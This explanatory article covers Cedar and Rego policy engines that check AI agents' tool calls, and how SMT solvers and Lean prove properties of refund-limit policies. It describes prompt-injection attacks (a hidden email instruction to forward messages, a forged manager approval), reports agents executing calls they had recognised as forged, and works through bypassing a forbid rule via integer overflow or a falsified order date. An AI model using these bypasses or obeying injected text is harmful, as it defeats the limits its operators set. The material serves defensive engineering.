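# Authorization policy languages for AI agent tool calls and what can be proved about them

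## Why agents' tool calls are checked by a separate policy engine

An authorization policy language is used to write rules about who may do what, and to which data or service, precisely enough for a program to apply them to each request as it arrives. Companies have long used such languages to control what employees and software services can reach, and vendors now offer them as a way to control AI agents. Two prominent languages for this are Cedar, developed by AWS (Amazon's cloud division), and Rego, a more expressive language from the open-source project Open Policy Agent. Because the rules have an exact meaning, software can sometimes prove facts about a whole set of them, for example that they never allow a refund above some limit. Such a proof covers only the rules, and showing that they prevent an actual harm requires several further assumptions.

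### Agents, tool calls and MCP

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and issues tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, reads that text, runs whatever function the model named, and returns the result to the model for the next round.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for tool calls. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the notes to its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A sample call in those notes has the function name "search" and one argument, the query "otters". A call that pays out money has the same form, with a different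 function name and different arguments.

Microsoft describes how an MCP call runs in an April 2026 post about its own security toolkit. The agent's client connects to a tool server and receives a list of tools with each one's name, description and parameters. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool and writes the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server, which executes it. No step checks whether the agent is allowed to make that call with those arguments.

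The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol required servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and advised clients to ask the user before sensitive operations, but it left the implementation up to them. The July 2026 version also puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, so a component between the client and server can block a tool without reading the message body. That component can ban refunds altogether this way, but to limit the size of a refund it must still read the body, where the arguments are.

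### A refund limit in the prompt

Suppose an online retailer's customer-service agent has a refund tool that takes an order, an amount and an order date. The retailer wants every refund to be less than $500 and made no more than 90 days after the order date. Customers sign in before they chat, so the retailer's systems can identify them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a similar agent that, without controls, could exceed its refund limit or look up one customer's data while serving another.

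The simplest way to set the limits is to write them into the agent's prompt. However, the model receives the retailer's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will process. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When a user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. In the retailer's case, an attacker might write in a customer complaint that a manager has already approved $2,000. Even without an attacker, a model can misread an order or invent an exception.

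The broadest evidence on how often such attacks work comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use.

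Newer models resist attacks better, in some tests by a lot. Anthropic reports that on a later benchmark, which Gray Swan built from such competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, and in 0.0% in the tool-use scenarios. The best model from another developer was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests.

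The problem remains despite these figures. Anthropic also tested its models on coding tasks against an attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Without extra filters, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker won at least once in 31 scenarios. Against Opus 5, the model with the perfect browser score, it won at least once in 27. Filters that inspect incoming text cut these counts to 18 and 11 respectively, which is an improvement but not the kind of limit the retailer wants. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, and real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known target, but they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The success rate also depends on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed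 on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of those in content that an agent processes.

These tests measure how well models resist attacks, but there is less evidence on whether a written rule in the prompt adds much. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent protected only by its safety instructions and found a violation rate of 26.67%. That was a small in-house test by a company introducing an alternative. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that in 25 of 509 logged executions, a model wrote that a claim was forged and carried out the call in the same response. Other models in the study held back once they had spotted the forgery, so the effect of a prompt-level defence depended on the model.

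The most direct comparison is in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), which tested two small open models in 156 attack episodes per defence. A warning in the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 67% to 65% for the smaller model, and from 86% to 55% for the larger one. A rule-based check outside the model, with permissions tied to the user's task, reduced the rates to 1.3% and 7.7%. Marking untrusted text and adding a second model as a detector worked better for the larger model, reducing its rate to 0%, but worse for the smaller one, at 12%. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and defences of this kind have tended to fail against attackers who adapt. Aljumaily and colleagues only simulated adaptive attackers, and their own results for the larger model contradict the simulation's assumptions about how fast such defences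 wear down.

### Moving the decision outside the model

The alternative is to treat the model as untrusted and enforce the limit where the model's output cannot change it. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent issues a refund call, the gateway turns it into a request with four parts: a principal (the signed-in customer), an action (process a refund), a resource (the thing acted on, which in AWS's examples is the gateway itself) and a context (the order, the amount and the order date). The gateway passes this request to a policy engine, a program that evaluates it against the written policies and returns allow or deny. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool only if the engine returns allow.

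Security engineers call the engine the policy decision point and the gateway the policy enforcement point. The distinction is useful because the two can fail separately. An engine can return the right answer to every request it receives while a misconfigured gateway lets some calls through without sending them to the engine. Analyzing the policies would not reveal this problem.

Authorization is also distinct from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what the request describes. A customer's login authenticates the customer, but a $600 refund on that customer's behalf still needs to be authorized. MCP's terminology can mislead here, since the changes under "Authorization" in its July 2026 release mostly concern OAuth, a standard by which an application obtains a token that admits it to a server. Such a token may give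 the agent access to the refund tool, but it doesn't cap the amount of the refund.

The main attraction of a separate policy engine is that an attacker cannot override its rules with persuasive text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) attributes this to the rules being outside the model's context and the engine not interpreting prose. The system in that paper also fails closed, meaning that an error in the engine blocks the action. AWS's gateway blocks every call unless a policy permits it.

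A retailer could get much of this by writing the $500 limit into the refund tool's own code, which the model also can't change. AWS accepts that such checks are more robust than prompts. But it argues that they become hard to audit once they are scattered over many tools and services, whereas policies kept in one place and written in one restricted language can be analyzed mathematically. This seems right, but it concerns management and proof more than resistance to attack. A check inside the tool can even have an advantage, since it can look up the order in the retailer's database.

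A person could instead approve each risky call, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends keeping a human in the loop, but AWS warns of approval fatigue. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer with no rule-based check to filter requests first, facing a compromised model that kept resubmitting them. A severe action got through in every episode. The result depends on assumed rates of human error, but even without the fatigue effects, a severe action got through in 92.6% of episodes, because a small chance of a miss adds up over many requests.

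Packaged products that check agents' tool calls with a separate policy engine are recent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced the preview of Policy in AgentCore, a Cedar-based component of its platform for running agents, on 2 December 2025. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the component's general availability on 3 March 2026. By April 2026 Microsoft had an open-source toolkit in public preview that accepts rules in Rego or Cedar.

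### Solvers, proof assistants and what their answers mean

Testing a policy on sample requests leaves out almost all the possible combinations of customer, amount and date. Another approach is to use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data can be made true.

To check that the retailer's policies never allow a refund of $500 or more, a tool first translates the policies into a formula that is true of exactly the requests they permit. For a permitted refund, the amount is less than $500 and the current date is no more than 90 days after the order date. The tool then adds the negation of the desired property, that the amount is $500 or more, and passes the combined formula to the solver. No amount is both below $500 and at least $500, so no request can make the formula true, and the property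 holds for every possible request.

Suppose the retailer believes that the policies also rule out refunds after 60 days. The solver can make the resulting formula true with, for example, a $20 refund on an order from 75 days ago. This request is a counterexample because it violates the property, and it usually shows the author what to fix. Solvers do not always finish. For some kinds of formula, no method can guarantee an answer, so it matters a great deal what a policy language lets authors express.

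Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written by a person or a program. An SMT solver typically answers a question about one particular set of policies, while Lean suits general statements proved once, such as that the translation from policies into formulas is correct for every policy in the language. Without such a proof, a solver's answer might be right about the formula but wrong about the policies.

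An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails. An unsound tool might report to the retailer that no refund of $500 or more can pass when one for $900 would. An analysis is complete if every violation it reports is real. An incomplete tool might report a violation for a refund whose amount is text, even though the schema (the declaration of which attributes exist and their types) rules that out. Soundness is more important for safety, but it is easy to achieve on its own. A tool could be sound by reporting a violation every time, but its reports would then be useless.

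### From a proved policy to a prevented harm

Suppose a solver has shown that the retailer's policies respect both limits. This establishes only the first of the six premises needed to conclude that the agent cannot do the damage the retailer feared.

1. The policies have property P. Here P is that every refund they permit is for less than $500 and falls within 90 days of the order date given in the request.

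2. The engine checks every call. AWS describes its enforcement as covering traffic routed through the gateway. If the agent also holds a password for the payment system, or can run commands on a machine that does, it can pay out money without the engine receiving any request.

3. The request describes the call truly. The customer's identity comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model writes the amount and the order date. For the amount this does little harm, because the tool pays out whatever figure the engine has checked. The order date is a statement about the past, and a model that enters last week's date for a year-old order passes the 90-day rule.

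4. The rules cover sequences of calls where sequences matter. Ten refunds of $400 each satisfy a $500 limit. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit judges calls one at a time and does not yet connect individually permitted calls that together do harm.

5. P is what the author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a page of product documentation, states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then gives a policy that permits only amounts below 500. A customer owed exactly $500 gets nothing. The slip is a small one, but a solver asked to confirm that no refund exceeds $500 would find nothing wrong.

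6. P excludes the harm. Behind the strictest rule-based check that Aljumaily and colleagues simulated, the attacks that remained used permitted actions with bad content, such as a report that was false or an email that carried a phishing link. The retailer's counterpart is a $60 refund, well inside the 90 days, to a customer who never sent the goods back.

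## How a Cedar policy decides a request

Cedar's rules for reaching a decision are short enough to work through by hand, using the retailer's two refund limits.

### The refund limits as Cedar policies

A Cedar policy has an effect, a scope and optional conditions. The effect is either permit or forbid. The scope restricts which principals, actions and resources the policy applies to. The conditions follow the word "when" or "unless" and test further details, such as the tool's arguments. The retailer could write its two limits like this:

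```
permit (
  principal in Group::"customers",
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"store"
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.session.today - context.input.order_day > 90 };
```

For simplicity, amounts here are whole dollars and dates are whole numbers of days since 1 January 1970. Day 20,700, for example, is in September 2026. The model writes `amount` and `order_day` as arguments of the tool call, and the gateway adds `today`.

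The engine evaluates each policy separately. The result is true if the request fits the scope, every "when" condition is true and every "unless" condition is false. Otherwise it is false, or it is an error if a condition can't be computed, for example because it uses an attribute that doesn't exist. The Cedar documentation gives the rule for combining the results. If any forbid is true, the decision is deny. If no forbid is true and at least one permit is, the decision is allow. In every other case it is deny. For a request r and stored data d:

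allow(r, d) ⇔ eval(p, r, d) = true for some permit p, and eval(f, r, d) = true for no forbid f

Suppose a customer, Ana, asks the agent on day 20,700 for $120 back on an order from day 20,670. Ana is in the customers group, the action and gateway match, and 120 is less than 500, so the permit is true. The forbid's scope also matches, but the order is 30 days old (20,700 − 20,670), which is not more than 90, so the forbid is false. The engine returns allow and lists the permit as the determining policy.

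If the order dates from day 20,500 instead, the permit is still true, but the difference is 200, so the forbid is also true. The engine returns deny and lists the forbid as the determining policy. If Ana asks for $650 on the recent order, neither policy is true. The engine again returns deny because nothing permitted the request, and the list of determining policies is empty.

The designers chose these rules partly to make policies easier to read. Only a permit can grant access, so a reader doesn't have to work out what the absence of a rule implies. A forbid overrides every permit, including any added later. If a colleague adds a policy next year that permits Ana to do everything, the agent still can't refund the order from day 20,500.

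### Entities and the hierarchy

Ana, the gateway and the refund action are all entities. A policy refers to an entity by its type and an identifier, as in `Customer::"ana"`. An entity can have attributes, such as a customer's country, and parents. The `in` operator tests whether one entity is the same as another or descends from it through any number of parents. If Ana belongs to a gold-members group and that group belongs to customers, then Ana is in customers. The retailer can therefore enrol a new customer by changing data, without changing a policy.

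The engine doesn't store any of this. The application supplies the relevant entities with each request, so wrong or missing data can lead to a wrong decision.

The Cedar documentation advises against using usernames or other names that can be reassigned as identifiers, since a new employee called Alice could inherit permissions left behind by an earlier Alice. The refund example in AWS's own documentation comes close to doing this, because it permits refunds to anyone whose login token has the username "John".

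### The schema and the validator

A misspelled attribute name is valid Cedar syntax. If the retailer's permit tested `context.input.amuont`, evaluation would fail on every refund request, and no customer would get a refund. A schema makes it possible to find such mistakes before the policy is used. It declares the entity types, their attributes and possible parents, and, for each action, the types of principal, resource and context a request can have.

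The validator compares each policy with the schema. According to the Cedar documentation, it reports problems such as unknown names, actions applied to the wrong type of resource, comparisons of text with numbers, and the use of an optional attribute without first testing that it is present. It also warns about conditions that can never be true.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the validator type-checks a policy against every action in the schema, with every combination of principal and resource types allowed for that action. Suppose the gateway also has an order-search tool with no `amount` argument. When the validator checks the refund permit against the search action, the test `action == Action::"process_refund"` is certain to be false. The validator gives the test a special type, False, and skips the rest of the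 policy, which avoids a false alarm about the missing amount. The validator also tracks which optional attributes the policy has already tested, so the policy can safely use `order_day` after `context.input has order_day &&`.

Much of the schema for an agent can come from its tools, because an MCP server already lists each tool's arguments and their types. The Cedar project publishes a generator that converts this list into a schema (Cedar, 2025). The user also writes a short stub that names the types for users and servers and any facts that should accompany every call, such as a timestamp. In the README's example, a tool for reserving time has a required integer argument, `hours_needed`, and an optional one, `priority`. The generator turns the tool into an action whose context contains `hours_needed: Long` and `priority?: Long`. Long is Cedar's 64-bit integer type, and the question mark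 marks an optional attribute.

AWS's AgentCore generates its schema automatically in a similar way. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, integer arguments become Longs, but arguments declared as general numbers become Decimals, which Cedar's `<` operator doesn't accept. The AWS refund example tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so it validates only if the tool takes the amount as an integer. To handle a refund of $19.99, the retailer's tool would have to count in cents, or the policy would have to use the separate `lessThan` function.

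A permit or forbid on AgentCore can use only the tool's arguments as context. The 90-day rule also needs the current date. Under the schema AWS documents, the retailer could apply the rule there only by adding today's date as a tool argument, which the model would fill in.

A generated schema also changes when the tools do. If a new version of the refund tool renames `order_day`, the old `forbid` policy still refers to an attribute that requests no longer contain, so its evaluation fails. Cedar's documentation recommends reviewing all affected policies after any schema change. When a third party runs the tools, someone has to notice the change before that review can happen.

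### What Cedar leaves out

A Cedar decision depends only on the policies, the request and the entities supplied with it. Policies can't contain general loops, read files, contact other systems or change any data. They also can't look up earlier requests or read a clock.

Cutler and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which a more expressive language is harder to evaluate quickly, prove safe and analyze precisely. Cedar's restrictions ensure that evaluation always finishes and that no policy can affect the evaluation of another. They also make it possible to translate policies into formulas that a solver can always decide, which is the basis for proofs about particular policies.

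They also make Cedar fast. In the paper's tests of a document-sharing application, the median decision took 4.0 microseconds with five each of users, groups, documents and folders, and 5.0 microseconds with fifty of each. Most of the paper's authors worked at AWS. The tests measured evaluation with all data already in memory, so a real gateway would take longer. Even so, the engine adds very little delay compared with the time a language model takes to write a tool call.

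Some omissions are easy to work around. Cedar has no division, so a rule that a refund can't exceed a fifth of the order total has to test whether five times the refund is at most the total. Other omissions mean that part of the rule has to be enforced outside Cedar. A limit of three refunds a day requires a count of earlier refunds, which Cedar can't keep. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents that can run Cedar before each tool call, keeps the counts for its rate limits in the agent's saved state, so the proofs about Cedar don't cover them. According to its documentation, the counts leak between agents that share one authorization handler.

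### When a policy fails to evaluate

The engine ignores any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. This is cautious for a permit, since ignoring it can only reduce what the agent may do, but an ignored forbid blocks nothing, so the request can still go through if some permit is true.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any policy produces an error. They rejected this because an application that works well with 100 policies could start denying everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. According to a comment in Cedar's production source code, the developers also debated other ways of handling errors, but the code only supports skipping the policy that produced the error.

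The validator rules out almost all errors for policies that pass validation and requests that conform to the schema. The documentation lists three exceptions: integer overflow, references to entities missing from the supplied data, and badly formed IP addresses or decimals. The third applies only if the user turns off the validator's default strict mode.

Overflow is the exception that affects the retailer. A Long can't be larger than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 or smaller than −9,223,372,036,854,775,808. The Cedar documentation gives the example of adding 1 to the largest Long, an expression that passes validation and then fails when the engine evaluates it. The retailer's forbid subtracts `order_day` from `today`. Suppose an attacker gets the model to request a refund of $450 with `order_day` set to the smallest Long:

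20,700 − (−9,223,372,036,854,775,808) = 9,223,372,036,854,796,508

The result exceeds the maximum Long value by 20,701, so the forbid policy produces an error and the engine ignores it. The permit policy is true because 450 is less than 500, so the engine allows the refund even though the request gives the order's age as about 25 quadrillion years.

An attacker who controls the date has an easier option, which is to enter last week's. The overflow therefore adds little danger in this particular case, but it would matter more in a forbid that the attacker couldn't get round with a plausible lie. It is also easy to avoid. The retailer can rewrite the rule so that it never does arithmetic on a number from the model:

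```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input has order_day &&
  context.input.order_day >= context.session.today - 90
};
```

The engine now computes 20,700 − 90 = 20,610. The absurd date is smaller, so the "unless" condition is false, the forbid policy applies, and the decision is deny.

The new version, which uses `unless`, also denies a request that leaves out the date. If the tool's description makes `order_day` optional, the validator requires a `has` test. The obvious way to add one to the original policy, `when { context.input has order_day && ... }`, passes validation, but the condition is false when the model omits the date, so the forbid doesn't apply.

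A more ordinary mistake could have the same effect as the overflow. The validator's guarantee holds only for requests that conform to the schema, and the engine doesn't check conformance by default. Suppose the model writes the order date as the text "2026-01-15" instead of a number, and the gateway passes it on unchecked. The original forbid then fails with a type error, and the engine allows the refund. Cedar provides separate functions for checking requests and entity data against the schema, and a gateway that handles model-written arguments should use them.

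The engine also reports every error alongside its decision, so a gateway can refuse any request for which a forbid has failed. Blocking calls only when the engine crashes would miss the overflow example, because there the engine works as designed and returns an ordinary allow. *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* (Olivier, 2026) announced a strict mode for Cerbos, another policy engine, that turns errors in conditions into explicit denials.

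### What Lean proves about the engine

The Cedar team wrote a model of the language in Lean, the proof assistant, and proved general statements about it. The model is itself a program that can evaluate requests. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that the team proved. Four of them matter most here:

- **Default deny.** If no permit is true, the decision is deny.
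- **Forbid overrides permit.** If any forbid is true, the decision is deny.
- **Order independence.** Neither the order of the policies nor the presence of duplicates changes the decision.
- **Validator soundness.** If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never produces a type error.

The other three are that every allowed request satisfies some permit, that the engine can safely pick out the relevant policies before evaluating them, and that Cedar's functions always terminate.

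Some of these results are much harder to prove than others. The rule for combining policies is only a few lines of Lean, and default deny follows from it almost immediately. That proof doesn't show much, but it is useful because it protects the property when someone later changes the code. Validator soundness is the hard result, and its proof takes up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof in the 2024 version. AWS puts the work at 18 person-days.

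The exact wording of these properties also matters, because they all hold in the overflow example and the agent still refunds the 25-quadrillion-year-old order. "Forbid overrides permit" applies only to forbids that evaluate to true, and in this example the forbid produces an error. Validator soundness doesn't prevent the refund either, since it excludes overflow and assumes that the request conforms to the schema.

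There is little reason to doubt the proofs themselves. Lean checks each step with a small core program, and others have written independent checkers. Lean's *Test "cedar"* reports that several of these accept the entire Cedar development, which is 15.9 million lines when exported. A mismatch between the Lean model and the software that makes the decisions is more likely than an error in the proofs.

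### From the Lean model to the production code

The production engine is written in Rust, and the team has not proved it correct. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean code in production instead, but Lean compiles to C code that is hard to debug, and few developers know Lean. They also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged that the tools for this were not yet good enough.

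The Cedar team used differential random testing to check the Rust engine against the Lean model. A program generates random inputs, each with policies, entities and a request, and runs both the model and the engine on them. If their results differ, at least one has a bug. The generator creates a schema first, then entities that fit it, and then policies and requests about those entities, because most purely random policies would refer to things that don't exist and be of little use as tests. In 2024 the team ran each test for six hours a day, long enough for millions of inputs in most tests.

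The tests complement the proofs. By the time of the 2024 paper, work on the proofs had exposed four bugs, all in the validator, and random testing had found another 21. Ten of these were disagreements between the Rust code and the model. In one, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses and the model didn't. Tests of the Rust code alone found the other 11 by checking properties such as whether a policy stays the same after the code prints it and reads it back.

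One of the four bugs from the proof work could make the validator run forever. Testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely unlikely to come up at random. The paper's appendix lists nine bugs that testing missed. The most worrying was in the Rust evaluator, which implemented the `in` operator incorrectly. That operator decides whether Ana counts as a customer. The developers fixed the bug before they released Cedar as open source, but it shows that this kind of testing can miss a serious error.

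Agreement on millions of inputs is strong evidence that the Rust code follows the model on ordinary policies, but weaker evidence about rare combinations. The number of inputs can also overstate how much was tested. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one of the main generators were just "true" or "false", which tested very little. The team added another generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

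The 2024 figures are out of date, but the method is still in use. Torlak's *SymCert* (2026) describes a verified model of the engine and type checker, production code in Rust, and daily differential testing. According to the Lean project, the team releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date. This adds work to each new feature, though the amount varies. Torlak reports that adding tags (key-value pairs attached to entities) to the model and its proofs took one day, while adding a type for dates and times took 26. AWS no longer owns the project alone. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many open-source infrastructure projects, accepted Cedar in October 2025 at the Sandbox level, its earliest stage (CNCF, *Cedar*).

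Some of the software around the engine has no Lean model, including the parser, which reads the text of policies, and the libraries that connect Cedar to other programming languages. Random testing missed some of the parser's bugs because the generators produced only well-formed policies. In July 2026 the vulnerability database OSV published two flaws in CedarJava, the project's Java library, each with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes how the library could confuse plain records with entities when it passed data to the Rust engine. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) describes how an attacker could insert Cedar code through a value that the library failed to escape. Updates have fixed both flaws, but until a company installed them, its Java gateway could have sent the engine a request or policy that the company didn't intend.

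## What can be proved about a set of Cedar policies

The theorems proved in Lean about default deny and validation hold for every set of Cedar policies. They don't show whether the retailer's own policies limit refunds the way the company wants, but an SMT solver can check that.

### The permit set and five questions about it

The permit set of a group of policies C contains every request that C allows. A decision also depends on stored data, so each member of the set is a pair, a request r together with entity data d:

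permits(C) = {(r, d) : C allows r when the stored data is d}

Both r and d must conform to the schema. The set is too large to list, since the amount of a refund alone can take 2⁶⁴ values. The solver instead works on a formula that describes the set and is roughly as long as the policies themselves.

Torlak verified five analyses of permit sets. In the table below, C stands for the formula that is true of exactly the members of C's permit set. A property holds if the formula in the last column has no solution, and any solution is a counterexample.

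| Analysis | Property | Formula given to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Denies all | C permits nothing | C |
| Allows all | C permits every request | ¬C |
| Implies | C₂ permits everything that C₁ permits | C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ |
| Equivalent | C₁ and C₂ permit the same requests | (C₁ ∧ ¬C₂) ∨ (¬C₁ ∧ C₂) |
| Disjoint | No request is in both permit sets | C₁ ∧ C₂ |

The tool runs each analysis separately for every combination of action, principal type and resource type in the schema. It can therefore report that an edit changes which refunds customers can get but has no effect on order searches.

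Every member of a permit set is a single request, so none of the five analyses can find harm that builds up over several permitted calls.

### A company rule as a ceiling

Suppose the retailer's finance department has a rule for all of the company's agents, that no agent may ever refund $1,000 or more. The "implies" analysis can check this if someone writes the rule as a Cedar policy set that permits everything the rule tolerates:

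```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };

permit (principal, action, resource)
unless { action == Action::"process_refund" };
```

The company never deploys these policies. They serve only as an upper bound, and the rule holds if they permit every request that the real policies permit. The permit with the `unless` clause allows every action other than a refund, so the check doesn't fail because of actions the rule doesn't cover.

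For refunds, the solver looks for a request that the real policies permit and the ceiling doesn't. The real policies permit only amounts below 500, and the ceiling excludes only amounts of 1,000 or more. No amount meets both conditions, so the rule holds.

AWS used this technique before Cedar existed. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues give an example in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, in which a university wants files in its computer science storage to be readable only from its own network. The administrator writes a policy that permits reading the files from that network and permits all unrelated actions, then checks that the real policy permits nothing more. This method lets policy authors state properties in the language they already use.

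The finance department could also deploy its rule as a forbid, which would block large refunds even if another policy permitted them. But anyone who can edit the policies can delete or weaken a forbid, and the engine ignores a forbid that produces an error. It makes sense to combine the forbid with an inclusion check, which runs before deployment and accounts for both problems because it examines the combined effect of the policies about to go live.

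Swapping the two sides of the check tests whether the policies permit at least a given set of requests, rather than at most that set. For example, the retailer might want customers to always be able to get a refund of less than $20 on an order from the past month. It writes a policy that permits exactly those refunds and checks that the real policies permit all of them. No forbid policy can express this requirement, and the check would fail if a new forbid policy accidentally blocked any of those refunds.

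### Exempting Platinum customers

Now suppose the retailer decides to exempt its Platinum customers from the $500 cap. It leaves the 90-day forbid alone and changes the condition of the refund permit to:

```
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 ||
  (principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
   principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum")
};
```

Before deploying the change, the author wants to know which requests the new policies allow that the old ones didn't. This check is short enough to do by hand. Let G mean that the principal is in the customers group and the resource is the store's gateway, and let a be the amount. Let T mean that the customer's tier is Platinum, and L that the 90-day forbid is true. Then:

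before = G ∧ (a < 500) ∧ ¬L

now = G ∧ (a < 500 ∨ T) ∧ ¬L

The formula for "allowed now, not before" is:

now ∧ ¬before = G ∧ (a < 500 ∨ T) ∧ ¬L ∧ ¬(G ∧ (a < 500) ∧ ¬L)

Any solution must make G true and L false. The last bracket is then false only if a is at least 500, and once a is at least 500, the bracket (a < 500 ∨ T) requires T. The formula simplifies to:

G ∧ ¬L ∧ T ∧ (a ≥ 500)

This has solutions, so the new policies allow at least one request that the old ones deny. In one counterexample, Ana is in the customers group with the tag `customer_tier` set to "Platinum", and she requests a $500 refund on day 20,700 for an order from the same day.

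The opposite formula, before ∧ ¬now, can be true only if the amount is below 500 and (a < 500 ∨ T) is false, which is impossible. So nobody has lost access, and a comparison tool would report that the new policies are more permissive.

So far this is what the author intended, but the new policies violate the finance department's ceiling. The formula now ∧ (a ≥ 1000) also has solutions, such as a Platinum customer asking for $1,000 or $50,000, because the author removed the old cap for Platinum customers without setting a new one. Adding `&& context.input.amount < 1000` inside the Platinum bracket fixes the problem, since an amount of 1,000 or more then fails both alternatives.

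### Mistakes that the analyses catch

AWS gives several examples of faulty policies for an agent's refund and discount tools. In one, the policy's author used "and" where they meant "or", so a refund permit requires the customer's tier to equal both "Gold" and "Platinum". No tier can equal both, so the policy never permits anything, and the "denies all" analysis detects this.

Another policy permits a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100, if it is less than 100, or if the customer is Platinum. Every quantity passes one of the first two tests, so every customer gets the discount. The "allows all" analysis detects this.

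Two policies can also conflict. In AWS's example, one policy permits refunds of less than $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds of less than $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Any refund below $100 is also below $500, so the forbid always overrides the permit and Gold customers get no refunds. Whoever wrote the forbid probably meant "more than" instead of "less than." Reading either policy alone wouldn't reveal the conflict.

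The most instructive example is an edit that looks stricter than it is. A policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes limited-edition products. The author adds a further condition to the "unless" clause, so that it now applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 units. Extra conditions usually narrow a policy, but this one narrows the exception. If q is the quantity and E means that the order includes limited-edition products:

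now ∧ ¬before = (q ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(E ∧ q > 200) ∧ ¬(q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬E)

which simplifies to E ∧ (50 ≤ q ≤ 200). AWS gives the instance of 73 limited-edition units, an order that the old policy excluded from the discount and the new one doesn't. The tool's report lists refunds as "Equivalent" and bulk discounts as "More permissive".

AWS's AgentCore checks policies for logical errors when someone attaches them to a gateway, and rejects them if it finds an error. But someone still has to read the report from a comparison, because a more permissive policy may be what the author wanted, as with the Platinum exemption.

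Developers can run similar checks themselves. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced an open-source compiler that turns policies into formulas, and a command-line tool that uses it. The tool compares two policy sets and looks for problems within a single set, such as a permit already covered by another permit. AWS describes the tool as a reference implementation that includes only some of the checks developers could build on the compiler.

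The announcement gives an example of an edit that accidentally removes access. A photo-sharing application has one long policy that lets people view their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits it into two permits and a forbid on private photos, which is easier to read. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy test into an "unless" clause on the permit for public photos makes the two versions equivalent.

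Whether two policy sets are equivalent can also depend on the schema. Cutler and colleagues split each policy that permitted a list of actions into several policies that named one action each. The two versions were equivalent until the researchers added a child of a listed action to the schema. The original policies used `in`, which covers child actions, and the new ones used `==`, which doesn't. The retailer should therefore rerun its comparisons after any schema change, even if nobody has edited a policy.

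### How policies become formulas

The derivations above used a single letter, either true or false, to represent "the principal is in the customers group". A tool that has to be right about every policy needs a more careful translation that treats both the request and the stored data as unknowns.

The compiler starts with the request. For a chosen action, principal type and resource type, it declares an unknown principal, resource and context, each with a type that the solver supports. A Long becomes a vector of 64 bits, a string stays a string, and a record becomes a structure with one field per attribute. An entity becomes a structure that holds only its identifier.

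The compiler represents the stored data with uninterpreted functions, which the solver may define in any way that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. One function maps each customer to a record of attributes, and another maps each customer to the set of groups above the customer in the hierarchy. The test `principal in Group::"customers"` then becomes the statement that the second function's output for the principal contains the customers group. Since the solver can choose any functions that fit the schema, a single formula covers all the data the retailer might store.

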